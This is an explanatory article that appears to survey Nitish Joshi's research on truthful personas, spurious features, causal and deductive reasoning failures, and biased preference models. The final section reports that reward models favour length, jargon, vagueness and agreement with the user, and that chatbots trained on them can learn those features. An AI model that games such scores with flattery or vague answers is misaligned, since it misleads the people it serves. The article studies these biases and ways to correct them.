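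A model with information about whether the example is true has zero loss on true examples and a loss of log₂ N bits on false ones, for an average of (1 − ρ) log₂ N. This is H₂(ρ) lower than the average loss without that information. The reduction is largest at ρ = 0.5, at 1 bit for each such prediction, and falls to about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Training therefore still rewards a model for tracking truth when falsehoods are rare, but the reward is small.

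The model can use the clue only if it has learned the correct first attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues found that it learns the facts first. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of training, and it then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in false examples. A linear probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute after a false statement.

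They also worked out how a simplified version of this model does it. The vectors the model computes from a subject and from its matching attribute largely cancel out, so a true pair leaves a shorter vector than a false one. A normalization step then rescales the vectors to the same length. This magnifies the model's next prediction after a true pair, making it more confident.

Larger models seem to differ in the details. Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B's training on web text and found that memorization and the accuracy of truth probes rose together for most of training. They found no sign that normalization creates the separation in this model.

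#### Evidence from real text and a larger model

The hypothesis also depends on falsehoods clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a dataset of what they describe as news articles, in which annotators labeled each mention of an event. Two mentions from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" with a probability of 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected if the labels were independent.

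But these labels record whether an event happened according to the text, not whether the text is true. For *MAVEN-Fact*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge from the text alone whether an event is a fact, a possibility or an impossibility. In "The ship did not sink", the sinking is certainly false, but the sentence may well be true. The figures therefore show that *denials* cluster. False claims seem likely to cluster too, since some websites publish many of them, but this dataset is not evidence for that, and its articles come from Wikipedia (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*).

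The test on Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, is more convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language someone speaks. It gave the correct answer 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. The probing of Alpaca included no such intervention. However, every sentence was about languages, so the model may just have inferred that this list was unreliable. The persona hypothesis also predicts that false statements about languages should make a model less truthful about vaccines, but this experiment did not test that.

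#### Where the two accounts differ

On both accounts, models keep track of truthfulness because it is correlated across statements and therefore helps them predict text. The accounts differ mainly in how a model recognizes it. Ravfogel and colleagues say the persona account assumes that true and false assertions are worded differently. That description fits the examples of formal tone and citations, but not the arithmetic experiments, where truthful and untruthful agents use the same symbols and differ only in their names and answers.

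A recognizable style would let a model judge a source on a subject it knows nothing about. The co-occurrence mechanism can't do this, because the model needs at least one statement it can check against what it has memorized.

The accounts also treat falsehood differently. In the four-token data, the correct attribute is always the most common one and errors are random, so a model can only become less certain after a false statement. Joshi and colleagues' untruthful agents share particular false beliefs, which a model can learn and predict. This is closer to how conspiracy theories work. In their setup, a model could also favor a reliable minority's answer over a popular error, a case the co-occurrence data can't represent.

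### Changing the personas in pretraining data

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, have since added a persona to the pretraining data of actual language models. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted, and had another model write short first-person reflections based on it. They inserted these reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the selected text was harmful and half was benign. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained with the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in its final stage, and some never. All were then fine-tuned as assistants in the same way.

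On moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, models trained on reflections from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than models given them only at the end. The first group also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the second favoured learning and creativity. Adding the reflections late worked at least as well as including them from the start for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into harmful answers.

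In smaller models, third-person reflections had little effect on how well they followed the constitution. This suggests that the voice matters as well as the content, as one would expect if the models were learning a persona. The benefit on moral dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning with answers in that persona's voice. Minder and colleagues call this "persona binding", and it fits the persona selection model, in which later training picks out a character the language model has already learned.

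Minder and colleagues treat truthfulness as a value that a model can prefer in a dilemma, such as whether to report that drug-trial results were fabricated or hide this to keep the drug available. They did not test whether the models had become better at avoiding common misconceptions. The study also cannot test the "only if" in the persona hypothesis, because even the models that never saw a reflection learned from ordinary web text, where reliable sources may well share features.

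## Joshi's studies of spurious features and reasoning errors

Many of Joshi's other papers are about whether a model that gets the right answers has learned the right thing. Two that came before the persona paper are about spurious features in general. They help with the question of whether the features that mark truthful text are spurious, which the persona paper leaves open. In later papers, Joshi looks for similar shortcuts in causal and deductive reasoning, and in the models that score chatbots' answers.

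### Counterfactually augmented data

Counterfactually augmented data is one way to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. People change an example just enough to flip its correct label, and researchers add the edited copy to the training data. The parts left unchanged then appear equally often with both labels, so the model should learn to ignore them.

In practice this often didn't help. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that such edits had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggested that this is because the edits also teach a model to ignore useful features that nobody edited.

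Their example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If a lady's two children are eating a pizza, it follows that they are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence produces a contradiction. A model trained only on this pair learns that the verb decides the label. It will miss the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children", which a model trained on ordinary examples might catch.

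Joshi and He make this precise with a toy model. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two groups of features:

x_r ∼ N(yμ_r, I)

x_s ∼ N(yμ_s, I)

N(m, I) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1 for every feature. The robust features x_r always relate to the label in this way, but the relation between the spurious features x_s and the label may change at test time. The training data doesn't distinguish the two groups, so a linear model fitted to it uses both. Adding an edited copy of each example brings the model's weight on the spurious features to zero. The copy has the opposite label, and its robust features are moved by −2yμ_r, which puts them around the average for that label. Its spurious features stay the same, so they no longer correlate with the label in the combined data.

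The model also gives zero weight to any robust feature that the editor leaves alone, so whether the edits help overall depends on how much of the robust signal they cover. Suppose that μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, and let a be the edited features' share of the squared length of μ_r. Joshi and He measure error against a model that uses all the robust features and no spurious ones, on test data where the spurious features have become uninformative. The mean squared error is then 1/6 without edits and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with them, so the edits do harm if they cover less than half of the signal. The threshold in the paper's own proposition is higher, at about 0.77, but the conclusion is the same.

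To see whether this happens with real edits, they sorted human edits to SNLI, a language inference dataset, into six types. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on training sets of 1,400 examples each. The baseline set had only unedited examples, and each of the others paired 700 examples with 700 edits of a single type. The table gives accuracy in percent on four types of test example.

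| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Quantifier changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on each type of edit improved results on test examples with that type of edit and worsened them on the other types shown. Replacing whole phrases, a broader type of edit, transferred better. The effects were also milder on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Training on changed negations lowered scores on two other types by only two or three points, and training on replaced words helped on every type. Only 683 of the 9,427 BoolQ training examples were edits, so the model could still learn the unedited features from many ordinary examples.

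Accuracy on a different inference dataset, MNLI, rose substantially as Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. But with more than about 2,000 examples, unedited data did better. The edits also strengthened a known spurious feature. Sentences with a negation word are often contradictions in SNLI, and even more often in the edited data. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

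Larger edits may avoid some of this. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make larger edits, which beat human edits on most out-of-distribution tests of sentiment classification. This fits the explanation, although the two sets of edits differed in source as well as size.

### Necessary and irrelevant features

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue that researchers were calling two different kinds of feature spurious and treating them alike. One kind is like a director's name in a film review, which is just as positive if another name replaces Spielberg's. The other kind includes negation, which is odd to call spurious because a reader needs it. Without seeing the "not", nobody could tell that "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential compounds over time.

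They distinguish them with two probabilities from the study of causation. Let x be a feature, y a label and c the rest of the text. Y(x) is the label the text would have with the feature, and Y(¬x) is the label it would have if something else replaced the feature.

- The probability of necessity is P(Y(¬x) ≠ y | x, c, y). Given a text that has both the feature and the label, it is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label.
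- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y(x) = y | ¬x, c, not y). Given a text that has neither, it is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

Averaging over contexts gives each feature a single probability of necessity and a single probability of sufficiency. A feature's spuriousness is 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. A director's name has a low value for both probabilities, so it is irrelevant to the label. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so a model should use it, but only together with the words around it.

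Joshi and colleagues tested two common remedies on one feature of each kind, using RoBERTa and MNLI. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they added to some examples. The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first.

The first remedy, balancing, selects training data in which the feature does not predict the label. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained on one group and tested on the other. With the exclamation marks, the choice of training group made little difference. With word overlap, models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. The two groups require different knowledge. In a high-overlap pair, the model may have to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", and in a low-overlap pair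 that northern Canada is cold. Balancing can still help with a necessary feature, because it gives more weight to rare combinations, but it can't make a model handle both groups equally well.

The second remedy erases the feature from the model's activations by repeatedly training a linear probe to find it and deleting the direction the probe uses. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was mostly gone from the activations, and accuracy on the hardest examples had dropped sharply. Erasing the exclamation marks reduced accuracy only slightly. The activations combine a necessary feature with others, as in "not good", so erasing it also destroys the combinations.

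Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, discusses the stricter view that every simple correlation between a word and a label is spurious. Joshi and colleagues reject this as a goal for necessary features, because the correct label depends on them. But their definitions are hard to apply, since someone has to judge what label an altered text would have. The definitions can also give strange results. In one of their artificial tasks, the label depends on whether the first two symbols match, and a 2 anywhere in the sequence reverses it. They use the 2 as an example of a necessary spurious feature. But adding a 2 always flips the label, so its probability of sufficiency is 1, and by their definition it isn't spurious.

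### Are the marks of truthful text spurious?

One can easily apply the two probabilities to the marks of truthful text by treating "true" as the label, though neither the persona paper by Joshi and colleagues nor the paper that defines the probabilities does this.

A formal tone and a list of citations are then irrelevant, because adding or removing either doesn't change whether a statement is true. A source's record on other subjects is also irrelevant, since rewriting a website's page on vaccines wouldn't change whether its page on the weather is right. Under the persona hypothesis, these features correlate with truth because the same sources produce both. So everything a model could use to recognize a truthful source, short of checking the claim itself, has low probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

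The word "no", which appears often in TruthfulQA, is a necessary feature. Changing "no" to "yes" in a correct answer about blood type and personality makes the answer false, but "no" is not the right reply to every question. Adding questions whose true answer is "yes" would penalize a model that always says no, but would not teach it which answer to give.

The results on exclamation marks suggest that balancing or erasing tone and citations should do little harm. That is plausible when the model has learned the relevant facts, but otherwise a source's style and record may be the only evidence it has. The two probabilities measure whether changing a feature would change the label, and a feature can be good evidence for a label even if changing it would not. For example, someone who trusts the Centers for Disease Control over InfoWars on an unfamiliar disease is relying on a feature that is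 irrelevant in this sense, and is usually right to do so. The risk is that an unreliable source can copy a reliable one's style.

### Causal inference

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, asked whether models can infer causes from descriptions of events, or only repeat causal claims they have read. As in the arithmetic experiments, they used synthetic data so the model could not already know the answers. They invented 100 events, named event1 to event100, and a graph of which caused which. Then they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 36,000 short texts about the events that never stated what caused what. The texts contained three kinds of statement: which event came first, whether two events happened in the same place, and whether one would have happened without the other.

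To test the model, Joshi and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to statements such as "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "there is no causal relation". In the first experiment, they trained it only on sentences about the order of events in time, which always mentioned the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y". For pairs in which X did cause Y, the model chose that answer 92.6% of the time when it was worded "X causes Y", but only 1.9% of the time when it was worded "Y is caused by X". A model trained on sentences like "Y followed X" scored 0% on the first wording and 100% on the second. Both models had learned only which event the text mentions first, rather than anything about time or cause.

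Versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters made the same mistake. Ordinary text may contribute to it. Joshi and colleagues looked at 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, in a large collection of text, and found that when cause and effect were mentioned near each other, the cause came first about 61% of the time. Reversing the order of mention in as few as 10% of the training sentences greatly reduced the error.

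With the order of mention randomized, the smallest model drew some conclusions correctly:

| Statement in training | Correct conclusion | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.9% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.7% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

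Larger models did better than chance on the last row but not on the third. Awkward wording may partly explain the results in the third and fourth rows, because the counterfactual texts included questions such as whether event3 would happen "if event3 has only one cause, and event48 did not happen".

The models also committed the post hoc fallacy, concluding that X caused Y because X came first. All three sizes did this more often than chance, and the larger ones did it more. But Joshi and colleagues tested the fallacy on pairs in which X was the cause, so the models were reaching a true conclusion from evidence that did not support it. This makes the first row of the table hard to interpret, because a model that wrongly infers from the order of events that X caused Y will also say that Y did not cause X, and will get credit for valid reasoning.

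Joshi and colleagues tried to correct this by adding explicit statements about the causes of some events. The model stopped treating order as proof of causation, but it then mostly answered "no causal relation" for pairs it had not been told about. That answer was also false for those pairs, and the test had no option for "the evidence doesn't settle this".

Later studies of other models support the same conclusion. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that some models became much less accurate when the text named the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the causal relation. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including three reasoning models, to fill in the steps between causes and effects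 that people had linked in arguments about climate change. Human raters found the chains coherent, but after questioning the models about individual steps, the researchers concluded that the models relied mostly on association for their answers.

### Longer, wider and compositional proofs

Joshi also worked with Abulhair Saparov, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and others on *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples* (2023). OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the examples a model was trained on or shown. In this paper, the test proofs are more complex than the examples in one of three ways. Longer proofs have more steps in a row. Wider proofs need more premises at a single step, such as showing that Alex is a cat, is hungry and is indoors before drawing a conclusion. Compositional proofs combine deduction rules that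 the examples used separately. A model that only imitates the form of its examples should have trouble with all three.

Scores from 2023 are out of date, and AI systems can now prove major open results in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) lists it among reported solutions that suggest models have some capacity to reason out of distribution.

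Models can still fail on much simpler problems when these take many steps. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight models lists of facts and rules and asked whether a statement followed. The problems took up to 22 steps, while earlier benchmarks of this type had stopped at about five. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 67% of the time at 20 steps, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the models were near chance beyond 10 steps. Longer proofs also came with more text, so the researchers tested four of the models again with the amount of text held constant. Accuracy still fell, from 85.5% with no steps to 68.3% with ten.

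Width and composition seem to cause less trouble, at least for models that write out their reasoning. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on proofs up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. Models that wrote out their steps generalized well on broad, shallow problems, but on narrow, deep ones they did worse than models that answered directly. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that wrote out their steps stayed accurate on nine-step tasks that included an operation that had previously appeared only on its own.

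*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), which Joshi co-wrote, studies whether transformers can learn to find a path through a graph, or network of connections, a skill that proofs depend on. Small transformers learned to do this almost perfectly when the training data ruled out shortcuts, but they were less likely to learn it as the graphs grew. Neither using larger models nor having them write out their steps solved the problem.

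### Biases in preference models

Developers use preference models to score a chatbot's answers, to train it and to compare it with others. If the preference model relies on a spurious feature, the chatbot can learn to produce that feature. Joshi co-authored *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

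They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared the models' preferences with those of human raters. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The training data for the four reward models they tested may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers in that data used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's preferences but −0.12 with human preferences on the rewritten pairs.

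Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this with counterfactual data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark. Most of the gain came from vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Disagreement rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for answers that agreed with the user, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Each feature had only 100 test pairs, so these smaller changes are uncertain.

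Bharadwaj and colleagues cite the earlier finding that generic counterfactuals can fail for lack of variety, and describe their own as different because each one targets a known bias. Their edits add a spurious feature and leave the label alone, whereas the edits that Joshi and He studied changed a useful feature to flip the label. The newer method therefore doesn't depend on an editor finding every useful feature. It can still create a new correlation, because the feature always belongs to the losing answer in the added pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed in ordinary examples to limit side effects, and attribute the worse results on lists and agreement to overcorrection. The reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.
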